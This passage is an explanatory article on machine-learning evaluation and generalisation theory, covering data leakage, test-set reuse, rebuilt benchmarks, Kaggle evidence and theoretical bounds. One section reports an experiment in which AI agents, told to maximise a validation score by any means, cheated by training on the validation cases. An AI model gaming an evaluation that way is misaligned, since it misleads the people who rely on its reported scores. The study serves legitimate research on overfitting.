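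The reason is the classical result that, given the inputs, least-squares coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals. The coefficients alone determine how well the fitted line will do on new cases, while the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals. So the score contains no information about whether this particular line happened to come out better than most. Bates and colleagues point out that if a second hospital had patients with exactly the same inputs but a fresh set of outcomes, its cross-validation score would be as good a guide to the first hospital's model as the first hospital's own score.

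This matters when the number of inputs is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases. It hardly matters with 5,000 discharges and four measurements, because all the models fitted to such samples would have nearly the same error.

The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation are a bigger practical problem. Bates and colleagues simulated studies with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, roughly the proportions of Efron's prostate data, in which only four inputs affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The standard formula treats the 90 recorded errors as independent, but they are correlated because each case is used for both training and testing. The formula understated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. No formula based on one run can fully fix this, because Bengio and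 Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation does not provide an unbiased estimate of its own variance. Bates and colleagues repeat the procedure on many subsamples of the data, which brought the miss rate close to 10% in most of their experiments.

### Leakage

Leakage is any mistake that lets a predictor benefit from information it will not have in use. Some of these mistakes are easy to make with hospital records. An analyst might split the 5,000 discharges at random, so that some patients appear in both the training and the test data. They might fill in missing values, or pick the most promising inputs, using all 5,000 records before splitting them. They might include a billing code that clerks enter only after a patient has come back. In each case the test error will look better than it should, and the analyst will not be able to detect the problem from the score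 alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews in which researchers had checked published work for such errors. They counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The proportion of affected papers varied widely, from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to 156 of 171 in a review of papers predicting legal outcomes and all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

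These numbers don't give an overall rate, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. But few fields have looked systematically, and the same researchers guess in AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the total is a vast underestimate. Publication in a prestigious journal is little protection against these errors. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 oncology paper that appeared in *Nature* and gathered over 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

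Kapoor and Narayanan also checked the code of studies that predicted civil wars. Four of these studies had found that complex methods did better than logistic regression, but all four contained errors that nobody could have found by reading the papers. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had reused a data set with filled-in values, and the fourth had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better in any of the four, which is what Rudin would expect for noisy tables.

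So a test score is only as reliable as the procedure that produced it. A hospital buying a predictor should ask how the vendor split the data before asking how the network works.

### A million models, and one chosen after seeing the scores

Even a clean test set loses some of its value when people use it repeatedly. If a team tries a few hundred versions of a predictor on it and installs whichever scores best, part of that score is probably luck.

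If the team lists all its candidates before seeing any test scores, the correction is simple. With M candidates, allow each one a failure probability of δ/M. The chance that any of them strays outside its margin is then at most δ, and the margin becomes

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

M has little effect on the margin because it appears inside a logarithm. With 10,000 test cases, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.4 points for a single predictor and 3.0 points for a million candidates.

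But almost nobody works like that. People look at a score, change something, and test again. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that when a team changes its model because of an earlier test score, the model depends on the test data, and the standard argument no longer applies. The formula would have to cover every model the team might have built under every possible sequence of scores, which can be vastly more models than the team tries.

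In an extreme example, the outcomes are coin flips, so every predictor has a true error of 50%. An analyst makes 1,000 predictors that guess at random and asks only whether each was right on more than half of the 10,000 test cases. The analyst reverses the answers of those that were not, then has all 1,000 vote. On average, each predictor now agrees with the test outcomes about 0.4 points more often than chance, purely by accident, and voting combines these small advantages. The committee will be right on about 60% of the test cases but only 50% of new ones. For 1,001 predictors listed in advance, the margin would have been 2.3 points. That margin does not apply here because the test results determined which of 2^1000 possible committees the analyst built.

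### Limiting what the test reveals

The traditional remedy is to forbid adaptive choices by having researchers register their analysis in advance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed letting researchers adapt freely but controlling what they learn from the test data.

Their method, Thresholdout, lets the analyst do anything with the training data but allows access to the held-out data only through a program. The analyst submits a predictor, and the program compares its average loss on the two sets. If the losses are close, the program confirms this and reveals nothing more. If they differ, the predictor has overfitted, and the program returns the held-out loss with random noise added. The noise ensures that no answer depends much on any single record, a property called differential privacy, which computer scientists first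 developed to protect people in databases. The analyst therefore cannot learn the chance patterns in the test set that the committee of random guessers exploited.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with n, the number of held-out cases, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often. The guarantee still requires i.i.d. data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can answer more than roughly n² adaptive questions if an adversary who knows the true distribution chooses them.

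They also give a second argument, which needs no noise. Suppose everything the analyst has learned from the test set fits into k bits. Then at most 2^k different final predictors were possible, and we can use the formula for a list made in advance with M = 2^k. Twenty bits allow about a million possibilities, which gives 3.0 points again. The committee of guessers used 1,000 bits, which gives a margin of almost 19 points, easily wide enough to include its false advantage of 10. Asking a great many questions is harmless if the answers reveal little. (Counting the bits needed to describe a trained network leads to bounds of a different kind, which need no test set.)

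### Rebuilding two famous tests

Most research groups never adopted such safeguards. For years they compared image classifiers on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger pictures in 1,000 classes). The theory of adaptive reuse gave good reason to fear that much of the reported progress was not real.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took pictures from the original sources, limited the new ImageNet set to photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years, and copied the original labelling instructions. Then they ran published models from about a decade of research on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

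Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the model that had ranked first came third, the fourth came first, and AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom, stayed 64th.

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. The first is sampling error in the new test. With 10,000 images, that is at most about 1 point at 95% confidence and 2 points at 99.99%, so it cannot explain the 11-point drop. The second is the effect of reuse, or how much years of tuning had inflated the old scores. The third is the effect of any difference between the new images and the old ones.

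They attribute the drop in accuracy more to the new images than to reuse of the old test sets, mainly because later models gained more on the new images than on the old. Each extra point on the original CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on the original ImageNet test with about 1.1. If researchers had been fitting their models to quirks of the old test sets, the later models should have gained less on the new images.

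Recht and colleagues also showed that small choices about which images to include could produce drops of this size. To build ImageNet, paid workers had looked at grids of candidate pictures and selected those that belonged to a class. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, removed wrong labels by hand, and varied only what share of workers had to select an image for it to be included.

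| How they chose the new images | Average share of workers selecting an image | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images' selection rates | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 |
| The most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

Workers selected the original test images 71% of the time, so the matched set looks closest to the original by this measure, but it produced the largest drop in accuracy. The choice of images changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks (the standard kind for images) published after AlexNet.

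Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument that test-set reuse did not inflate the scores. If reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the pattern across models would look the same. Ruling this out would require test images from the original draw that had stayed secret.

The experiment casts at least as much doubt on the assumption of a common source. A careful team followed the original instructions to sample the same population again, but the new sample differed enough to lower accuracy by 11 points. Hoeffding's margin for the original test may have been correct, but it applied to a population that nobody could specify well enough to sample again. People did not find the new CIFAR-10 images noticeably harder, so nobody could have spotted the difference by looking at them.

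### Secret test sets on Kaggle

Competitions on the website Kaggle come close to comparing a reused test set with a fresh one. The organisers split each test set into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public score after every submission and may adapt to it as much as they like. They learn their private scores only when the competition ends, and those scores decide the winner. In most competitions the split is random, so any systematic gap between the two scores must come from reuse of the public part.

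In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no sign of overfitting in most. Overfitting was somewhat more likely among the best submissions, but even there its effect was typically less than one point of accuracy.

Most of the exceptions had other explanations. In a competition to decode recordings of brain activity, the test data came from only seven people and the organisers had not split it at random. Other competitions had tiny test sets, one with 209 public cases and another with 400. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that a change in the source of the data may be a more pressing danger than reusing test sets, and question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable.

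The Kaggle evidence is stronger than the rebuilt image tests because its splits are i.i.d., and it covers many more kinds of data and model. But ordinary research may overfit to its test sets more than the Kaggle results suggest. Kaggle competitors know that a private score will decide the prize, so they have a good reason to avoid fitting chance patterns in the public test data that researchers trying to top a public benchmark don't have.

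### Winning methods that fit into a few words

Reusing a test set does little harm in practice, even though a committee of random guessers can gain ten points from it. Recht and colleagues suggested that the models researchers build are too similar for a search among them to exploit many chance quirks of the test set. Another possibility, based on the bit-counting argument, is that researchers may see thousands of scores but draw only very simple lessons from them, such as "use a deeper network and train it for longer".

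This is hard to test on people, because they cannot forget the scores they have seen. AI agents can start again with no memory, so in June 2026 Bertran, Roth and Wu ran the experiment on them in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus work on eight tasks, ranging from census data to language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds each. After each round the agent saw its score on a validation set, the data used for choosing among models. A second agent then described the method behind each new best score in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent received only this description and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model.

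The third agent succeeded at 38 of 41 improvements, where success meant a score no more than 5% worse in relative terms. The descriptions were a dense shorthand for details such as the number of layers, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the batch size. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough, but performance collapsed at 8. With no description, the third agent only matched the first agent's opening attempt, so the short descriptions did communicate the discoveries.

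This formal guarantee is weak. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, the number of possible 32-token messages gives a margin of about 20 percentage points with 5,000 validation cases. It also covers only the third agent's copy, not the original model. The original agent's validation scores stayed close to its scores on a further set of cases it never saw, which is better evidence that it had not overfitted.

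Bertran and colleagues obtained much better guarantees by restricting what the agent saw. In a second experiment, they told it only whether each new model had beaten its best so far. This idea comes from the Ladder, a scheme Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competition leaderboards. The agent did as well as before or slightly better on all eight tasks. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible records of what the agent saw by its seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation cases, this gives a margin of 4.7 points. A sharper calculation for error rates reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points across five classification tasks. The actual gaps on unseen cases were between 0 and 1.9 points. The committee of random guessers would not work under this rule, because 1,000 random guessers would set a new best only about seven times and the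 analyst would learn almost nothing about the others.

Bertran and colleagues also ran a test that could have proved the explanation wrong. They gave agents direct access to the validation cases and told them to maximise the score by any means. The agents cheated, often by training on those cases. For 38 of the 102 improvements, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen cases. When new agents tried to reproduce the results from descriptions of up to 128 tokens, they failed on all 38 of these and on only six of the other 64. A description that short can usually convey a good method, but not the accidental details of thousands of cases.

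Several of these data sets have been public for years, so Claude may have seen parts of them in training, or advice that people had worked out using them. A few words in a description could then draw on knowledge that already depended on the test data. Bertran and colleagues reply that the agents had to search for many rounds and that very short descriptions failed, but they agree that data collected after the model's training would settle the question better.

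### Why rankings last better than scores

The models' scores fell by as much as 15 points on the rebuilt tests, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. This pattern is central to the explanation of why benchmarks have worked that Hardt wrote for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that rankings often carry over between very different data sets, even though scores do not carry over between similar ones. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks."

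His most striking example is *ImageNot* (2024), a data set of noisy pictures from the web that is as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it in other ways. Researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. The rebuilt tests showed that models already fitted kept their order on new images, while this result supports the separate conclusion that designs can keep their order when new models are trained on different data.

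Part of the explanation is statistical. When two predictors are tested on the same cases, most of the luck affects both equally. If they give different answers on only 2% of 10,000 cases, the margin of error on the difference between their error rates is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a single error rate.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of the rest, though they stress that it is only an illustration. Give each predictor a skill s and each image a difficulty, and let the chance of a right answer depend on the skill minus the difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the accuracy is

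Φ( (s − μ) / √(1 + σ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take two predictors with skills of 2 and 1.5, and set μ = 0 and σ = 1. Their accuracies are 92% and 86%. If the images become harder, so that μ = 0.5, the accuracies fall to 86% and 76%. Both scores are now wrong as forecasts, but the order is the same and the better predictor has lost less, just as in the rebuilt tests.

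The model assumes that one number sums up how good a predictor is. Breiman's equally accurate models, which reached their answers in different ways, suggest that this may not be true. Later ImageNet winners have brought little or no improvement over an older design on several collections of practical images, a category that includes images of leaf diseases and melanomas. A ranking is more durable than a score, but it can also fail when the new task requires something different.

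Hardt thinks rankings have become less reliable for language models. The models train on huge amounts of web text, and nobody outside the developer knows how much of it resembled the test, so a worse model may rank higher because it trained on more text like the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Current benchmarks also often combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can then change the order of the top models.

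A hospital choosing between two readmission tools can give some weight to a published ranking. But to find out how many returning patients either tool would miss, it needs to test that tool on its own recent discharges, and keep testing it. The blog post *train test split* (2025) describes a common routine for this, in which teams keep adding new cases to the test set and move the old ones into the training data. The post finds that this works well when the source of the cases changes only modestly.

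## Why large neural networks generalise when textbook bounds cannot say so

A held-out test can show that a network predicts well, but it does not explain why a network with dozens of weights for every training case would. Since the 1970s, statistical learning theory has given conditions under which low training error implies low true error, but large networks do not meet them.

### Bounds that cover every predictor in a class

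A generalisation bound has to cover every predictor that fitting might select. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis therefore looked for classes H in which

P( |R_S[h] − R[h]| ≤ ε for every h in H ) ≥ 1 − δ

Statisticians call this property uniform convergence. If a class has it, the bound holds however a program chooses its predictor from the class.

Most classes contain infinitely many predictors, so counting them does not help. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a class can label a fixed set of cases. A class shatters a set of cases if it contains a predictor for every possible assignment of "yes" and "no" to them. A class's VC dimension, the best-known measure of its capacity, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but they cannot split any four points in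 all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Rules that weight the four LACE measurements and apply a cutoff have a VC dimension of 5.

If a class can shatter the training cases, a perfect fit was available whatever the outcomes had been, so achieving one is no evidence that the predictor has found a pattern. The predictor that stores every patient's outcome by discharge number is an example. When the VC dimension d is well below the number of cases n, one version of Vapnik's bound limits the gap to

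√( (d·(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

With 5,000 discharges, 95% confidence and d = 5, the bound is 9.7 percentage points. At d = 500 it is 63 points, and by d = 2,000 it exceeds 100 points and so rules nothing out.

The central result of the theory, as Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, is that a class has uniform convergence for every distribution if and only if its capacity is finite. This gives a precise reason to prefer simple classes. But a class can be so simple that even its best predictor is poor, and the theory gives no formal way to judge when this is the case. Vapnik's compromise was to order classes by capacity and choose the predictor with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for its class's capacity.

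### Networks that fit random labels

The capacity of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so these bounds guarantee nothing useful for large networks. But the risk of poor generalisation may be smaller than capacity suggests. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of cases. It might never reach the more erratic functions that a network could compute.

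Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one of the ten classes at random, then trained several standard networks with the same settings they had used for the original labels.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Real labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
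|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 100% / 86% | 100% / 10% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 | 100% / 76% | 99.8% / 10% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.74 | 100% / 52% | 100% / 10% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1.21 | 100% / 51% | 99.3% / 11% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network reached 95% training accuracy on random labels.

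This result rules out a family of bounds. If a bound holds for every distribution and depends only on the network, the training method and the number of cases, it must be at least 90 points for Inception, because that is the gap when the labels are random. The bound is no lower for real labels, because nothing it depends on has changed, but the gap there is only 14 points. VC bounds have this problem, and so do bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on the given sample. Zhang and colleagues also ruled out uniform stability, a measure of how much the training method's output can change when one case changes, because it does not depend on the labels.

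The usual precautions against overfitting did not explain the difference either. Training Inception without either weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or randomly cropped copies of the images lowered its test accuracy only from 89% to 86%. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of its random labels when trained with such precautions.

Any explanation of why networks succeed on real data must therefore involve the labels, since only the labels differed between the two runs.

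### Bounds that grow with more data

Many theorists responded by considering only the networks that training reaches, for example those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the resulting bounds could get worse with more data. They trained a five-layer network on increasingly large samples of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by about 63%, but two leading bounds rose almost fivefold. This happened because the bounds depended on how far the weights had moved, and the weights moved further when there was more data to fit. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

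Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no bound based on uniform convergence can work, no matter how someone narrows the class. Their simplest example is a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the signal and a very large number, D, that carry only random noise. Training multiplies each input by its label and uses the sum as the weights.

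The classifier is right when its score multiplied by the correct label is positive. In this set-up, the signal contributes +4 to that product on every case. On a new case, the noise contributes about zero, give or take 32√(n/D), so the classifier is almost always right when D is much larger than n. On a training case, the noise contributes about +32 because the weights include that case's own noise. The total is then about 36, so the training error is zero.

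If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training case, the scores become 4 − 32 = −28 and the classifier gets every case wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed data set was as likely to occur as the original. Uniform convergence requires training and true error to be close for every predictor on every typical data set at once, including this classifier on the reversed data. The bound must therefore be close to 100 points, even though the actual gap is close to zero. Restricting the bound to classifiers that training produces does not help, because each has its own reversed data set.

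They found the same effect in a wide network trained in the ordinary way to tell two nested spheres apart. They conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points, which hardly affect new cases.

The proof covers specially constructed examples and leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with weight decay. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, 2020) studies a linear regression problem where ordinary uniform convergence fails. It shows that a weaker form, covering only predictors with zero training error, can explain why the fit with the smallest coefficients succeeds. The proof is also consistent with Vapnik's theorem because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence may be necessary for learning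 under every distribution and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Whether a network generalises depends on how well its inductive bias suits the labels. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, shows that no method can generalise without such a bias.

Suppose each case consists of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 possible cases and 2^128 possible rules for labelling them. A program is given the correct labels for 64 cases and must predict the other 64. Of the possible rules, 2^64 agree with the labels it was given, one for each possible way of labelling the unseen cases. So whatever the program predicts, it is wrong on half the unseen cases on average over those rules. The same is true for any training data, so every learning method has an average error of 50% on unseen cases over all possible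 rules.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, simulated this small example. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 rules that fitted its data predicted no better than chance. To predict well, a learner also needs some reason to favour one fitting rule over another.

The theorem does not imply that all methods are equally good in practice. It gives every rule the same weight, and nearly all the rules are patternless. Fewer than one in 100 million can be written down in 100 bits or less. If the world were like that, the error on held-out tests would almost always be near 50%, and nobody would use machine learning. The theorem averages over worlds that are mostly unlike ours, so it cannot show that a network's bias is wrong for ours.

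Mingard and colleagues found that a network with randomly set weights computes simple rules far more often than complicated ones. They could weaken this bias towards simplicity in a certain type of network by increasing the spread of the initial weights. The altered networks still fitted their training data perfectly, but they predicted much worse when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complicated, both the original and altered networks predicted badly. This is better evidence that the bias helps networks generalise than simply observing it, because the experiment varied the strength of the bias and performance changed with it. However, the main experiments used only seven inputs.

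### Bounds that depend on description length

A bias towards some predictors can also produce a bound. When a team tested M predictors in the previous section, each received an equal share of the total failure probability δ. The shares do not have to be equal. Before seeing any data, give each possible predictor h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δ·P(h). The total is still at most δ. Putting this share into Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for every h at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

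R[h] ≤ R_S[h] + √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / (2n) )

A natural choice is to fix a binary code for predictors and set P(h) = 2^(−L), where L is the length of h's description in bits. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. The term ln 1/P(h) becomes L·ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit.

With a million training cases, we can be 95% confident that a trained network that compresses to 100,000 bits has a true error at most 19 percentage points above its training error. If we instead store its 10 million weights at 32 bits each, the limit on the gap is 1,053 points, which is vacuous. The bound depends on the size of the compressed file, not on the number of weights. With this much data, it is informative only if the file is smaller than about 2.9 million bits, and it guarantees a gap of at most one point only if the file is no larger than about 280 bits.

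Unlike capacity bounds, this bound can distinguish Zhang's two runs. If a network has memorised random labels, anyone with the images can recover the labels from it. Its description must therefore be about as long as the list of labels, which takes at least 3.3 bits per image with ten classes. The bound on the gap is then at least √(ln(10)/2), or 107 percentage points, however many images there are. A network trained on real labels may have a much shorter description.

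Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that the weights P need not be correct in any sense or relate to how the network was trained. The bound still holds if P is chosen badly, though it will be loose.

Storing every weight exactly is wasteful if slightly different values would predict just as well. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid this by covering a whole cloud Q of similar networks. Every prediction comes from a network drawn at random from Q. One common form is

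average R over Q ≤ average R_S over Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P, a distribution fixed in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as the penalty for adapting to the data. Suppose that under P a weight follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and training changes both the mean and the standard deviation to 0.5. The penalty is 0.64 bits, compared with 32 bits for storing the weight exactly. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to obtain useful bounds for small networks on handwritten digits.

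Both kinds of bound usually cover an altered network, either a compressed copy or one with noise added to its weights. Such a bound may not extend to the original network. Nagarajan and Kolter describe a linear classifier that, without its noise weights, is tiny and has an excellent bound. They prove that no method, including PAC-Bayes, can extend that bound to the original classifier, although the original predicts almost as well.

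### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, adapted the description-length bound to large language models. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which scaling laws suggest is the best use of a given amount of computing. For a typical model stored at 3 bits per weight, they estimate that the bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2, for a total of 3.8. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing among 45. The bound is far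 better than guessing, but it allows a much worse model than the one people have, because real gaps are tiny when a model sees each text only once or a few times.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues found much shorter descriptions of trained models in *Requential Coding* (July 2026). They train a student model on text it generates itself, and a teacher model trained on real text chooses which samples the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting weights and random seed can regenerate the candidate samples, so the description only has to record the teacher's choices. Each choice takes few bits when student and teacher nearly agree. The description's length therefore depends on how much the student learned from the teacher, regardless of how many weights it has.

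With this code, the certified gap for a student model with 247 million weights was 0.26 nats. This is not directly comparable with Finzi's 1.8, because the student predicts single characters from a set of 96, where random guessing gives a loss of only 4.6 nats. The previous best method, which stores each weight in 4 bits, is a fairer comparison, and the new bound was tighter even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding the weights did not make the model worse. The bound also improved as models grew, because larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, correctly predicting gradual overfitting.

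The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, and it does not extend to new documents. Because tokens within a document depend on one another, the theorem applies only to a rather artificial kind of new case, in which each next token is drawn afresh while all the preceding text stays fixed.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

Textbooks often draw test error as a U-shaped curve against model size. Error falls as the model captures more of the pattern, then rises as it begins to fit noise. For many modern methods, error falls again once the model is large enough to fit every training case. This is called double descent.

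Linear regression is enough to produce double descent. Suppose we have n cases and p inputs, the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and the outcomes contain noise with variance σ². When several rules fit the data perfectly, we choose the one with the smallest coefficients. On new cases, the noise adds an average squared error of σ²·p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and σ²·n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1.

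| Inputs | Average extra error from noise, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 98 inputs, the fit has hardly any freedom left, so the coefficients must take extreme values to fit the noise. With 1,000 inputs, infinitely many rules fit perfectly. The one with the smallest coefficients overall spreads the noise thinly over many of them, where it has little effect on a new case. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) liken the peak to a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing.

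Benign overfitting, in which a predictor fits noisy outcomes exactly but still predicts new cases well, also occurs to the right of the peak. Here too, success depends on a bias that suits the data. The signal must lie mainly in a few strong directions, which the smallest rule picks up first, and the noise must be able to spread over many weak ones. If all 1,000 inputs mattered equally, the smallest rule would miss about 90% of the real signal too.

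### Whether the old theory was enough

Wilson argues that none of these effects is special to neural networks. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that rises steeply for the higher powers. It fits both simple and complicated curves sensibly, although it can also fit pure noise. An older method, the Gaussian process, fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well, as Zhang's networks did. Wilson calls the common factor a "soft inductive bias", meaning that the class of predictors is very flexible but the method favours some without excluding the others. Decades-old description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds already cover this situation, so he concludes that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation.

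He is persuasive about the effects themselves, and he is right that not all existing theory failed when VC bounds did. It is more doubtful that the older bounds fully explain why networks succeed. Vapnik's theorems connect generalisation with the simplicity of a whole class of predictors. The newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual network, which has small weights or a short description, and present this as a familiar use of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with generalisation.

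The description-length bound holds for any weights P fixed in advance. If P had given a high weight to a bizarre, long-winded predictor that then fitted the data, the bound would cover it equally well. The guarantee comes from singling out a few predictors beforehand, and short descriptions are only one way to do that. The bound explains why a compressible network with a low training error will do well on new cases, but not why training finds compressible networks or why such networks can fit real data at all.

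Wilson still thinks deep learning is distinctive in some ways. For example, networks learn useful representations of their inputs, and one can often move between two trained networks through intermediate weights without the loss rising much.

### Choosing weights at random

Training might find simple networks because SGD has a special tendency towards them, but large networks may generalise without one. In October 2026, Madhow and Wang proved in *Deep lifts* that even a learner that picks its weights at random from all the settings that fit the training data, without regard to simplicity, generalises if some much smaller network could explain the data.

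A large network can contain a small one that uses only a few of its units. If the weights on connections into the small network from all the other units are close to zero, most of the remaining weights can take almost any value without changing the predictions. One small network therefore corresponds to an enormous range of settings for the large one. Functions that need more of the large network leave fewer weights free, so a random draw of weights is much less likely to produce them.

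For a small network of width w and depth d inside a large one of width W and depth D, the error on n cases is at most about w·d·W·D/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the large network is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, with about 10 million weights, and the small one has width 10 and depth 3, the number of cases needed for a given error is roughly proportional to 300,000 instead of 10 million or more.

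Nobody could run this learner on a real problem, but it may resemble SGD more than one would expect. Mingard and colleagues cite experiments in which SGD arrived at particular functions about as often as random sampling did. A bigger limitation is that the proof assumes a small network can explain the data, which is again an assumption about the world. Madhow and Wang extend the proof to data with some wrong labels, but their bound on the error is roughly the width times the share of wrong labels. At a width of 1,000, the bound is vacuous once more than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

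### Describing the training process

Other researchers want to calculate what training does step by step. Litman and Guo (May 2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, start from the fact that adjusting the weights to improve one prediction also changes others. The neural tangent kernel is a table of how strongly each pair of predictions is linked through these adjustments. Litman and Guo use it to divide the possible changes in a network's outputs into a "signal channel", where training reduces the error, and a "reservoir", where it does not. They prove that error left in the reservoir does not affect any prediction for a new case.

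Within the signal channel, SGD favours patterns that many cases share. Each batch pushes the weights partly in a direction common to most cases and partly in a random direction of its own. After 100 steps, the common pushes add up to 100 times one step, but the random ones partly cancel and add up to only about 10 times one step. In one experiment, Litman and Guo used the changes in a network's training predictions to calculate the changes in its test predictions. The calculated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.99, even though the kernel changed a great deal during training. Older theories of this type do not allow for such a change.

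They offer this as a single explanation of double descent, benign overfitting and grokking (when a network starts to predict new cases well, long after it has fitted its training data). In benign overfitting, the reservoir seems to account only for error that training has not removed. A network that fits every noisy label has no such error left, so the explanation there has to be that random pushes cancel out. The theory's main quantities also depend on the path training takes, so it is easier to use the theory to describe a training run than to predict one.

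Simon and colleagues expect work of this kind to grow into a "learning mechanics", modelled on mechanics in physics. They argued in April 2026 that theorists should try to predict average behaviour accurately instead of proving rigorous bounds on the worst case. They point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, to limits such as infinitely wide layers, and to regularities that recur across very different networks. The regression table above is a small example of this approach. Its formulas give the average error exactly, whereas Vapnik's bound would be vacuous for most of its rows. However, the formulas hold only for inputs that follow the assumed distribution.

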